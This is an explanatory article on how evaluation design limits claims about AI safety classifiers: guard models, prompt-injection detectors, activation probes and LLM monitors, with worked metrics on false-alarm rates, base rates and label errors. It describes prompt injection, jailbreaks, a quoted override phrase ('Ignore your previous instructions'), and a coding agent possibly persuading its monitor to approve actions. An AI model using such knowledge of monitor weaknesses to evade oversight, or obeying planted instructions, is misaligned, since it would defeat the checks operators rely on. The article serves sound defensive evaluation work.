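# How the design of an evaluation limits what can be claimed for a safety classifier

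## What a safety classifier does and how its accuracy is measured

A safety classifier is a model that scores how dangerous a text, a conversation or an AI system's action is, and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. An alarm may block a request, withhold an answer, stop an action or bring in a human reviewer, depending on the system. AI developers run these classifiers, also called detectors, alongside the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough on its own because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

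Anyone choosing or vouching for a safety classifier needs to know how often it misses real danger and how often it interrupts harmless work. Developers usually report this in one or two accuracy figures, which depend on both the classifier and how the developers tested it.

### Four kinds of detector

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model as a language model that checks prompts, answers or both against a safety policy, separately from the model that does the user's work. The two models in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) are examples. The operator gives them a written policy along with the content, and they reason about whether the content falls under the policy. The operator changes the rules by editing the policy.

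Some guards run before the main model and see only the prompt. Others run afterwards and also see the answer, which gives them more context to judge by (*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, 2026). Seeing both matters when an attacker tells a chatbot to call a dangerous chemical by an innocent name, because the answer then looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a classifier built to counter this trick, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in light of the prompt while the model is still writing.

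Prompt-injection detectors protect agents, which are language models that use tools to read email, fetch web pages or run commands. A prompt injection is text that an outsider plants in the material an agent reads, in the hope that the agent will obey it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector screens each tool output before the agent sees it, and the system either drops a flagged output or stops the task and asks a person. *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation for a small detector of the same name, includes a worked example in which "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a text that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions" and goes on to ask for something unsafe scores 1.000.

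A detector's definition of a dangerous prompt can be narrower than its name suggests. Meta's model card *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* defines a malicious prompt as one that contains an explicit attempt to override a model's existing instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or likely to work. A plain request for help with a poison does not meet that definition.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the model it monitors, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights and averages the results over the text. Probes add very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes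 to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can intervene before Gemini, Google's language model, continues its answer.

Averaging over a long input can hide a short dangerous passage among thousands of harmless tokens. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a moving average that favours recent tokens, and took its highest value as the score. Even with the same learned weights, the two rules give different scores and so make different detectors.

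The fourth kind is an ordinary language model prompted to act as a monitor. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, show two ways to get a score from such a model. In the first, they ask it to answer "1" for dangerous or "0" for harmless, then divide the probability it gives to "1" by the total probability it gives to the two answers. If the model reasons at length first, that probability no longer reflects its confidence, so they ask for a rating from 0 to 100 instead.

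Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this kind, which checks a coding agent's riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. Anthropic gives the monitor the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. Anthropic has since turned the monitor on by default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

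Developers also combine different kinds of classifier. Kramár and colleagues use a probe, which takes little compute, to classify inputs with very high or very low scores, and pass the uncertain ones to a language model.

### From scores to alarms

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a decision threshold, which someone has to choose. Many detectors default to 0.5, which isn't necessarily right for a given use. A monitor that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but the wording of its prompt can also make it more or less likely to raise an alarm. For example, Anthropic tells the first stage of its Claude Code monitor to "err on the side of blocking".

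The table shows the scores a hypothetical detector gives to 100 dangerous and 1,000 harmless cases. The detector uses only four different scores to keep the arithmetic short.

| Score | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 90 dangerous cases and 10 harmless ones. Three measures follow from those counts:

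- The **true-positive rate (TPR)** is the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. Many papers call it recall. Others give the remainder, here 10%, as the miss rate or false-negative rate.
- The **false-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous: 90 of 100, or 90%.

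Moving the threshold changes all three. At 0.7, the TPR falls to 70% and the FPR to 0.2%. At 0.2, the TPR rises to 96%, but the FPR rises to 10% and about half the alarms are false. A TPR gives very little information without the FPR at the same threshold, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

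AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a dangerous case and S⁻ the score of a harmless one. The table contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. The dangerous case scores higher in 95,060 of them and ties in 4,440, so the AUROC is (95,060 + 2,220) / 100,000, or about 0.973. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

As Gao stresses, an operator deploys a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold, not an AUROC. A second invented detector shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold an operator needs. It scores all 100 dangerous cases at 0.6, 20 of the harmless cases at 0.8 and the other 980 harmless cases at 0.1. Its AUROC is 0.98, higher than the first detector's. But an operator who can accept an FPR of at most 1% has to set the threshold above those 20 harmless cases, and the detector then catches none of the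 dangerous cases, while the first detector catches 90% of them at the same FPR limit.

For this reason many evaluations report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, often 1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a variant of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. This measure is less noisy than the TPR at a single FPR and leaves out thresholds no operator would use.

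### The base rate

The 90% precision in the table depends on a test in which one case in eleven was dangerous. Dangerous cases are rarely that common in real traffic. Their share of the population being screened is called the base rate, and when it falls, precision falls too, even if the TPR and FPR stay the same.

Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the detector screens a million cases with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. There are 100 dangerous cases, and it flags 90 of them. There are 999,900 harmless cases, and it flags 9,999 of those. Of 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, which is a precision of 0.9%. Written generally, with b for the base rate:

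precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

Raising the TPR hardly helps, because precision would still be just under 1% if the detector caught all 100 dangerous cases. Cutting the FPR to 0.05% leaves about 500 false alarms beside the 90 real ones and raises precision to about 15%. An FPR that low is achievable, since Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, counting both true and false flags. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

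Whether 15%, or even 0.9%, is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Ten thousand alarms per million cases may overwhelm a team of human reviewers, but may be acceptable if each one only triggers a second, more careful check by another model. The number of alarms also depends on what the detector screens. An agent may pass many tool outputs through it in one task, and each output can cause a false alarm.

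Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, can be high even when the detector catches nothing. If 1 case in 10,000 should raise an alarm, a detector that never raises one is right 99.99% of the time.

A precision figure should be reported with its base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors meant to predict misbehaviour, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. The invented detector, with its 90% TPR and 1% FPR, would have a precision of about 89% at that base rate.

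The mix of harmless cases also affects the FPR, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) argues. Some harmless cases look dangerous, such as a student's question about how a famous hack worked, and evaluators call these hard negatives. A detector that flags 0.5% of ordinary requests and 10% of hard negatives has an FPR of about 1% if hard negatives make up one in twenty harmless cases, and about 5% if they make up half.

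### The roles that data can play

Building and testing a detector requires several sets of examples, and the meaning of a score depends on which set it was measured on. Suppose a company builds a prompt-injection detector for an assistant that reads staff email. The company has two public collections of labelled texts, A and B, and later obtains a third, C. Each collection is a source, meaning one dataset or collection process with its own style, topics and labelling rules.

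| Role | Data in the example | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40,000 texts from A and B | Fits the detector's weights |
| Development data | 3,000 other texts from A and B | Compares versions, picks settings, finds bugs |
| Calibration data | 20,000 harmless staff emails | Sets the decision threshold and nothing else |
| Final test data | 2,000 further texts from A and B | Runs the finished detector once |
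| Source-held-out test data | 2,000 texts from C | Tests on a source that supplied no training examples |
| Transfer test data | Calendar entries and database records from the assistant's tools | Tests on a different kind of input |

Before the final test, the company has to fix the detector's weights, text preparation and threshold, as well as the planned analysis, so that no result from the test can change them.

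"Source-held-out" and "transfer" describe how a dataset differs from the training data, while "development" and "final test" describe whether results on it influenced the detector, so one dataset can have a label of each kind. For example, if the company scores three versions of the detector on C and ships the one that does best, C is still source-held-out but is also development data, and the company needs new examples for a final test.

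A dataset's role depends on how it is used, not on what it is called. Martin and Roger chose the learning rate, which controls how fast a model changes during training, by looking for the best performance on what they call a test set, so for that choice the set was development data. Anthropic likewise tuned the first stage of its Claude Code monitor on a collection that it calls a testset. Kramár and colleagues used their validation data not only to calibrate the threshold but also to pick the best of 100 training runs. These choices have to be made on some data, and none of this is improper, but it does affect what can be claimed from a score on the same examples.

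The company can now quote several true-positive rates for one unchanged detector. The rate on the development data measures performance on examples that helped the company choose this version. The rate on the final test measures performance on new examples from familiar sources. The rate on C measures how well the detector handles another collector's topics and labelling habits, often much less well than those it trained on. The rate on calendar entries and database records measures performance on a kind of input that the training data did not contain. These rates can differ widely and all be correct, because each measures something different. A reader can tell what a rate measures only by knowing how the company used the data behind it.

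## State the claim before measuring

Suppose the company with the email assistant announces that its prompt-injection detector is "95% accurate". The figure could be overall accuracy or the true positive rate, and neither is very informative on its own. Even if the company reported both the true and false positive rates, a buyer would not know whether the detector scores an email before the assistant acts on it, or how often it would interrupt someone whose assistant reads forty emails for one request.

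A claim that a test could support or refute specifies the behaviour detected, what the detector sees, when it scores, the population, the unit that a false alarm disrupts (such as a task), the baseline and the operating point (the threshold in use, with its TPR and FPR). Here is an example with invented figures: "In tasks that our staff gave the assistant in March, the detector scores each email before the assistant reads it, and sees the email but not the user's request. It raises an alarm in 80% of the tasks in which an email contains instructions planted by an outsider, and in 2% of harmless tasks. A keyword filter with the same false-alarm rate catches 35%." Changing any one of these details can change the figures even if the detector stays the same.

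AI developers have begun to ask for this precision in their own tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concerns tests of whole models, but its main point applies equally to detectors. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, and the claim is only as sound as those tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives the company's three priorities as defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting statistical uncertainty.

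Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic also wants developers to separate observational tests from causal ones. For the email detector, "flags 80% of injections" is an observational claim, while "prevents 80% of successful attacks" is a causal one that the company could support only by comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without the detector.

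*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading any safety evaluation by asking what the evaluators actually measured and what claims that supports. The two answers can differ greatly. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on an agent that operates web pages from screenshots. The probe separated clean screenshots from ones with a malicious banner with an AUROC of 0.998, which looks like near-perfect detection of prompt injections.

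The researchers then replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, in the same position, font and colour. The probe separated these screenshots from clean ones equally well, but its AUROC for telling malicious banners from gibberish was 0.489, about chance. It was somewhat better at telling malicious banners from ones with harmless instructions (0.718), so it may have picked up some of the content. The test had only 20 malicious screenshots, and the researchers added the gibberish comparison after seeing the 0.998 result. Still, they consider it defensible to claim that the probe distinguishes clean screenshots from this kind of attack on this dataset, not that it detects malicious instructions.

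### The eight fields of a claim

Gao proposes an "Operational Validity Contract", a list of eight fields to fill in before a result counts as evidence. Gao wrote it for probes, but most of it also applies to other detectors. The right-hand column shows what the email company might write.

| Field | What it fixes | Entry for the email detector |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property or behaviour to detect | An email contains instructions planted by an outsider |
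| Observability | The information available to a baseline at the moment of scoring | The text of the email, without the user's request |
| Identity | The item that may not appear in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets | An email thread, including every reply that quotes it |
| Timing | When the detector produces its score, relative to the action | Before the assistant reads the email |
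| Unit | What counts once when someone pays for an alarm | One task that a user gives the assistant |
| Comparator | The baseline, with its inputs, data and computing power | A keyword filter that reads the same text |
| Calibration | The population and the rule that set the threshold | Harmless staff tasks from February, with alarms in at most 2% |
| Cost | Delay, memory, review work and the harm done by wrong interventions | 30 milliseconds per email and two minutes of a user's time per alarm |

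A classifier's target can be a property of the input, a future behaviour, a property of a finished output or a cause inside the model. "This email contains an injection" and "the assistant will obey this email" are different targets, because assistants ignore many injections. If the classifier flags an injection that the assistant would have ignored, it is correct for the first target but raises a false alarm for the second. Evaluators of cheating detectors face a similar choice between attempted and successful cheating.

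Timing matters because a late alarm may help an investigation without preventing any harm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an output a model has produced when a correct alarm arrives. In its tests on mathematical problems, monitors with a single fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while more elaborate monitors caught more of them but much later. The better choice may depend on whether an operator wants to stop bad output early or find as much of it as possible. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of monitors that predict when an agent will fail, likewise reports ranking quality, the share of failed runs caught, the lead time of the first alert and the false-alarm rate separately.

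For a fair comparison, the baseline must have the same information as the classifier at the same moment. A very simple baseline can expose a faulty test. Li and colleagues also planted malicious text in page code and in tool outputs, and their probe reached AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A baseline that used four numbers about each step, and none of the text, reached 1.000 on both. One of those numbers was how much longer the input was than its clean copy, which is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. That baseline couldn't be deployed, because real inputs don't come with clean copies, but it shows that a detector could get a perfect score on this test without reading the injected text.

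The contract has no separate field for the population. Gao includes it under calibration, as the population used to set the threshold, and treats whether it matches the deployment population as something to check. The developers' own traffic may be a poor guide to the deployment population. *How we measure alignment* warns that monitoring results from OpenAI's internal use reflect its researchers' workflows and may not generalise to other deployments.

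A published claim can give the unit for detections, the reference and the operating point in one sentence. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses the safety of a conversation right after each of its responses. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations in which a stronger prompted classifier finds potential harm, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

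The 78% is a rate of agreement with another classifier, though, not the share of harmful conversations that the method catches. The figure excludes harmful conversations that both miss. There are probably some, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The meaning of the 1% depends on whether it is a share of conversations or of single assessments, since a long conversation is assessed many times.

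### Three levels of claim

Filling in the fields defines a claim, and Gao then separates three levels of claim by the evidence each one needs.

The weakest claim is *representation accessibility*, which means that a probe can recover information about the target from the model's activations. To support it, the evaluator only needs to freeze the probe after development and show, using AUROC, that it ranks held-out cases better than chance. For a detector that reads text, the equivalent claim is that its scores carry some information about the target.

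*Restricted predictive value* means that the detector adds predictive information beyond a named baseline. To claim this, the evaluator needs a competitive baseline that has the same information at the same moment as the detector, and an uncertainty interval for the gain that lies above zero. The interval must group related rows, because ten messages from one conversation are not independent evidence.

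The word "restricted" is there for a mathematical reason. A model computes its activations A from its input O by a fixed calculation, so anyone who knows O in full learns nothing more about the outcome Y from A. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

A probe can still beat a text classifier in practice, because the classifier may extract the same information less well or need more examples to learn it. But the gain is only over that classifier. A better one might match the probe, so the result does not show that the probe uses information missing from the text.

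*Alarm-policy validity* is the claim an operator usually wants: that this detector, with this threshold, is fit to raise alarms. Besides everything above, Gao requires

- a rule for turning many scores into one alarm per unit
- a threshold set on separate data, with enough independent harmless cases to justify it
- a final test with enough dangerous cases, their minimum number fixed in advance
- a TPR that reaches the pass bar, meaning the result fixed in advance as good enough, and a measured FPR within the budget
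- checks on whether the threshold still works on new data, and a statement of what alarms cost.

A detector can meet all of these requirements and still not help. Gao cites a case in which a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents succeed less often when it was allowed to intervene. Gao therefore assesses the benefit of intervening separately instead of inferring it from the quality of the alarms.

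### From errors per row to errors per task

Test sets usually consist of rows, such as single emails, messages or tool outputs, while one user task may contain many rows. If any row can trigger an alarm, the false positive rate (FPR) that users experience per task can be much higher than the FPR per row.

Let p be the FPR per row, and suppose that a harmless task gives the detector n chances to raise an alarm. The task runs undisturbed only if the detector stays silent all n times. If its errors are independent of each other, that happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

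FPR per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5% and n = 10, the chance of silence is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the detector interrupts 40% of harmless tasks. Gao gives the figures for several values of n:

| Chances per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR per task, at 5% per row | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

The errors are rarely independent. Emails in the same task may share a sender, a topic or a legal footer that the detector mistakes for an instruction. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, only bounds are available:

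p ≤ FPR per task ≤ min(1, np).

The lower bound holds because a task with a false alarm on its first email already counts as a task with a false alarm. The upper bound holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. If the troublesome footer appears in all ten emails of some tasks and in none of the others, and nothing else causes false alarms, the FPR per task stays at 5%. If false alarms never fall twice in the same task, it is 50%. Testing more unrelated emails would measure the 5% more precisely but would not narrow the range of 5% to 50% for the rate per task. To measure that rate, the company has to group emails by task and count the tasks with at least one false alarm.

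The bounds also help in planning. If errors are independent, the company needs an FPR per row of about 0.51% to keep the FPR per task at 5% over ten chances. An FPR per row of 0.5%, the 5% limit divided by ten, is low enough however the errors are related. Planning for the worst case is therefore only slightly stricter than assuming independence, although both figures are stricter than necessary when false alarms cluster in a few tasks.

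The detection rate and the false positive rate have to use the same unit. Suppose an evaluator counts a dangerous task as caught if any of its ten emails triggers an alarm. A detector that flags 5% of emails at random would then catch 40% of dangerous tasks, many of them through an alarm on a harmless email. Only the false positive rate per task, which would also be 40%, shows that the detector does no better than chance.

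The right unit depends on how people use the system. Schirmer and colleagues count a whole output as one unit and flag it if any step crosses the threshold. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's simulated conversations, the model fails the whole conversation if any response is inappropriate. If a system retries failed tasks, one request may include several complete runs. In one of Gao's two prospective tests, the unit was a set of ten attempts. An FPR for single attempts would not describe how often users of a system that retries face false alarms.

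### AUROC and performance at a threshold

AUROC is useful early in a project. A team comparing twenty possible signals has no threshold yet and may not know what false-alarm rate the eventual operator will accept. AUROC still lets the team compare the signals, even when their scores are on different scales. It also uses every pair of dangerous and harmless cases, whereas the TPR at a 1% FPR depends heavily on a few extreme scores. With 300 harmless test cases, three of them determine the threshold.

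McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used AUROC this way. They wanted to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's answer, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious consequences. They compared several probe designs and chose the one with the highest average AUROC, above 0.95, on their development data.

On the test data, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and the best language-model baseline caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They consider a much higher FPR acceptable where an alarm only triggers further analysis, and their probes catch far more cases at an FPR of 20% to 40%.

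Gao returned to this task and added a second one. The second task is to predict from a request whether the language model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse it, before the model writes anything. For each task, Gao compared a text baseline, a probe and a joint monitor that combines the two. For refusals, the baseline included forecasts from a larger language model. Gao set thresholds on separate data for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, then measured the results on the test data.

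| Setting and monitor | AUROC | TPR (measured FPR), 5% budget | TPR (measured FPR), 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs: text baseline | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes inputs: probe | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| High-stakes inputs: joint | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals: text baseline | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| Refusals: probe | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
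| Refusals: joint | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |

The joint monitors have AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at the 5% budget they miss 36% of high-stakes inputs and 28% of refusals. Neither reached Gao's pass bar of an 80% TPR at both budgets. That bar was chosen for this project, and another operator might accept a lower one.

Both ranking quality and cautious thresholds contribute to the misses. Gao's method sets thresholds cautiously. For high-stakes inputs, the joint monitor's measured FPR was 0.7% when the budget allowed 5%, so a less cautious threshold would have caught more. Caution explains little of the problem for refusals, where setting the probe's threshold for 5% without the safety margin would have raised its TPR only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

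AUROC can also hide an improvement. For high-stakes inputs, the joint monitor's AUROC is only 0.017 above the text baseline's, but at the 5% budget the monitor catches 64% of cases and the baseline catches 38%. The 95% interval for that gain is 15 to 43 percentage points. At the 10% budget, the gain is about 8 points and its interval includes zero. For refusals, the gains are about 11 points at the 5% budget and 4 points at the 10% budget, and both intervals lie above zero.

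Both studies were retrospective, meaning that people had already looked at earlier results on the same benchmarks. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the original training set. After Gao removed these, the joint monitor's TPR at the 5% budget was 70.7% on the remaining 762 requests, still about 8 points above the baseline's, so the overlap does not explain the gain. Gao claims only restricted predictive value for both settings. The two prospective tests, both on agents, supported only the claim that the signal was readable.

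AUROC and performance at a threshold can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained the refusal probe to rank cases well only where the FPR is between 0 and 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so a team choosing by AUROC would have rejected the retrained version. But that version worked better at a 10% FPR budget, where its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its measured FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

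This result was exploratory and came from someone who had already seen the test results. A similar attempt for the 5% budget failed, with the true positive rate falling from 71.9% to 57.4%. The result therefore does not show that training this way reliably produces better alarms.

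## Check what the labels measure

An evaluator computes a true-positive rate by comparing a detector's alarms with labels that mark each test case as dangerous or harmless, and treats those labels as correct. If many of the labels are wrong, or if they record a different property from the one the detector is supposed to find, the rate will be misleading no matter how many cases the test contains.

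### Six kinds of label

The company with the email assistant could label its test emails in at least six ways. The table lists them roughly from most to least reliable.

| Kind of label | How the company gets it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True by construction | It plants instructions in some of the emails itself | Planted attacks may differ from real ones |
| Adjudicated by experts | Two security specialists read each email and settle their disagreements | Expert time is costly, so there are few labels |
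| Crowd-labelled | Paid workers apply written guidelines | Workers miss technical attacks and read the guidelines differently |
| Judged by a model | A language model applies the guidelines | The model repeats the same mistakes, and the detector may share them |
| Matched by rule | A script looks for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" | The script misses paraphrases and flags articles about injections |
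| Inherited from the dataset's name | Every text in a collection called "injections" counts as dangerous | The collection includes harmless texts, or has only one class, so that a detector can succeed by recognising the collection |

The last three are weak labels, which take little effort to produce because nobody reviews each case carefully. The order is only a rough guide, since a language model with detailed guidelines may make fewer mistakes than hurried workers. For agents, replaying the tool calls to see what they do also produces labels that rank near the top of the table.

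The ranking concerns how often a label is wrong by its own definition, but a label can be correct by that definition and still not measure what the evaluator wants to know. Li, Fan and Zhuang knew which of their screenshots contained a malicious banner because they had inserted it, but their probe scored gibberish banners as high as malicious ones.

### Errors in training labels and in test labels

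A detector can tolerate some errors in its training labels. Random errors don't push the detector in any consistent direction, and the correct labels outweigh them. *LeanGuard* (June 2026) reports that F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and the TPR) fell by only 0.81 points for every 10% of labels corrupted. Systematic errors do more harm because the detector can learn them.

Errors in the test labels distort the measured rates, and a larger test makes the estimates more precise without correcting the distortion. Suppose that 2,000 of 20,000 test cases (10%) are dangerous, and that a detector has a true TPR of 95% and a true FPR of 1%. The labeller correctly labels 90% of the dangerous cases (its *sensitivity*) and 95% of the harmless cases (its *specificity*). Suppose also that the detector's errors are independent of the labeller's within each class, so the detector is equally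 likely to err whether the labeller got a case right or wrong.

| True class | Label | Cases | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| Harmless | Dangerous | 900 | 9 |
| Dangerous | Harmless | 200 | 190 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 17,100 | 171 |

The evaluator sees only the labels. The detector flags 1,719 of the 2,700 cases labelled dangerous, an apparent TPR of 64%, and 361 of the 17,300 labelled harmless, an apparent FPR of 2.1%. But a third of the cases labelled dangerous are in fact harmless. The detector correctly leaves nearly all of these unflagged, and the evaluation counts them as misses. More than half of the apparent false alarms are dangerous cases mislabelled as harmless.

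The distortion grows as dangerous cases become rarer. If they made up 1% of the test instead of 10%, about 85% of the cases labelled dangerous would be harmless, and the same detector would appear to have a TPR of only 15%.

A second detector that copies the labeller, mistakes included, would have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% on these labels, but its true rates are 90% and 5%. An evaluator comparing the two detectors this way would choose the second, although it misses twice as many dangerous cases and raises five times as many false alarms as the first.

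Label errors can make a detector look less or more accurate than it is, depending on how many of them it shares. It's likely to share them if the same labeller supplied its training labels, or if the detector and the labeller are both language models trained on similar data. The 78% that Zhang and colleagues report for Claude's self-assessments could therefore be too high or too low.

### Correcting for a labeller's errors

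An evaluator who knows how often the labeller errs can undo some of the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of dangerous cases, q₁ the labeller's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The labeller marks some truly dangerous cases and some harmless ones as dangerous, and together they make up a share

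p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, the labeller marks 2,700 of 20,000 cases, or 13.5%, as dangerous. The correction gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.10, which is the true share. The uncorrected share is too high whenever the true share is below (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), which is one third for this labeller. Most safety tests of whole models look for harm rarer than that.

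The formula corrects a single rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. To correct a detector's TPR and FPR, an evaluator can apply it separately to the cases the detector flags and the cases it doesn't. The detector in the example flags 2,080 cases, of which 82.6% have the label "dangerous". The correction changes this share to 91.3%, or 1,900 cases. Of the other 17,920 cases, 5.5% have that label, and the correction changes this share to 0.56%, or 100 cases. The detector therefore flagged 1,900 of 2,000 dangerous cases and 180 of 18,000 harmless ones, which matches its true TPR of 95% and FPR of 1%.

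This correction works only if the detector and the labeller err independently. The copying detector flags 2,700 cases, all labelled dangerous, and the formula gives a dangerous share of 112% among them. An impossible value like this is a sign that an assumption is wrong. If the detector shares only some of the labeller's errors, the corrected figure may be wrong but still look possible.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample that the judge has also labelled. Lee and colleagues call this sample a calibration set, although its purpose is to measure the judge, not to set a detector's threshold. The method treats the human labels as correct and requires the judge to be better than chance, so that q₀ + q₁ is above 1. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

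[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of test cases, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and dangerous cases in the human-labelled sample.

The correction is unstable when the judge is poor, because its denominator is then small. With a very large test, 100 human-labelled cases of each class and a true share of 10%, the 95% interval is about ±5 percentage points for the labeller from the example. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, it is ±43 points, and the evaluator would need about 90 times as many human labels to get back to ±5. When dangerous cases are rare, human labels on harmless cases help most, because the (1 − θ)² term dominates. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, for instance ten cases of each class, to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the classes.

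Lee and colleagues also state that the correction remains unbiased when the human-labelled sample and the test come from different distributions. This is true if the two differ only in how common harmful answers are, because sensitivity and specificity are each measured within one class, but not if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes from one to the other. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% throughout, but its specificity is 95% on the ordinary answers that people checked and 90% on answers to jailbreaks. If 1% of the jailbreak answers are harmful, the judge marks 10.8% as harmful, and the correction reduces this only to 6.8%.

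### One set of alarms under two sets of labels

Some label errors don't concern a case's class. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to warn when a language model is about to get stuck repeating itself. Claude Sonnet 5 judged which of the responses that reached the length limit had fallen into a loop, and marked the token where each loop began. Human reviewers then checked all of its verdicts in the test data, and the paper reports results under both sets of labels.

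The reviewers confirmed between 97% and 99% of the judge's loop verdicts for each of three models. They disagreed with the judge more often about where a loop began, moving the starting point in 26% of the confirmed loops from the model Apertus, 13% from Mistral and 8% from Llama. In ten of the 139 confirmed Apertus loops, the judge had put the start 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did. Any alarm between those two points comes after the loop has started but counts as an early warning under the judge's labels.

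The table gives the results for one Apertus probe, with its threshold set for false alarms on 5% of healthy responses.

| Test data | Labels | AUROC | Flagged share of the 256 tokens before a loop | Loops with an alarm before the start | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | Judge | 0.999 | 24% | 66% | 190 tokens before |
| Familiar sources | Human | 0.999 | 19% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
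| New sources | Judge | 1.000 | 29% | 58% | 68 tokens before |
| New sources | Human | 1.000 | 16% | 46% | 33 tokens after |

On the new sources, the probe appears to give early warning when scored against the judge's labels, but its typical alarm comes too late when scored against the human labels. AUROC hardly changes because it uses only the verdict on each whole response. The new sources contained only about 25 loops, so moving the starting points of a few had a large effect. For Llama and Mistral, the choice of labels changed the share flagged before a loop by at most about one percentage point.

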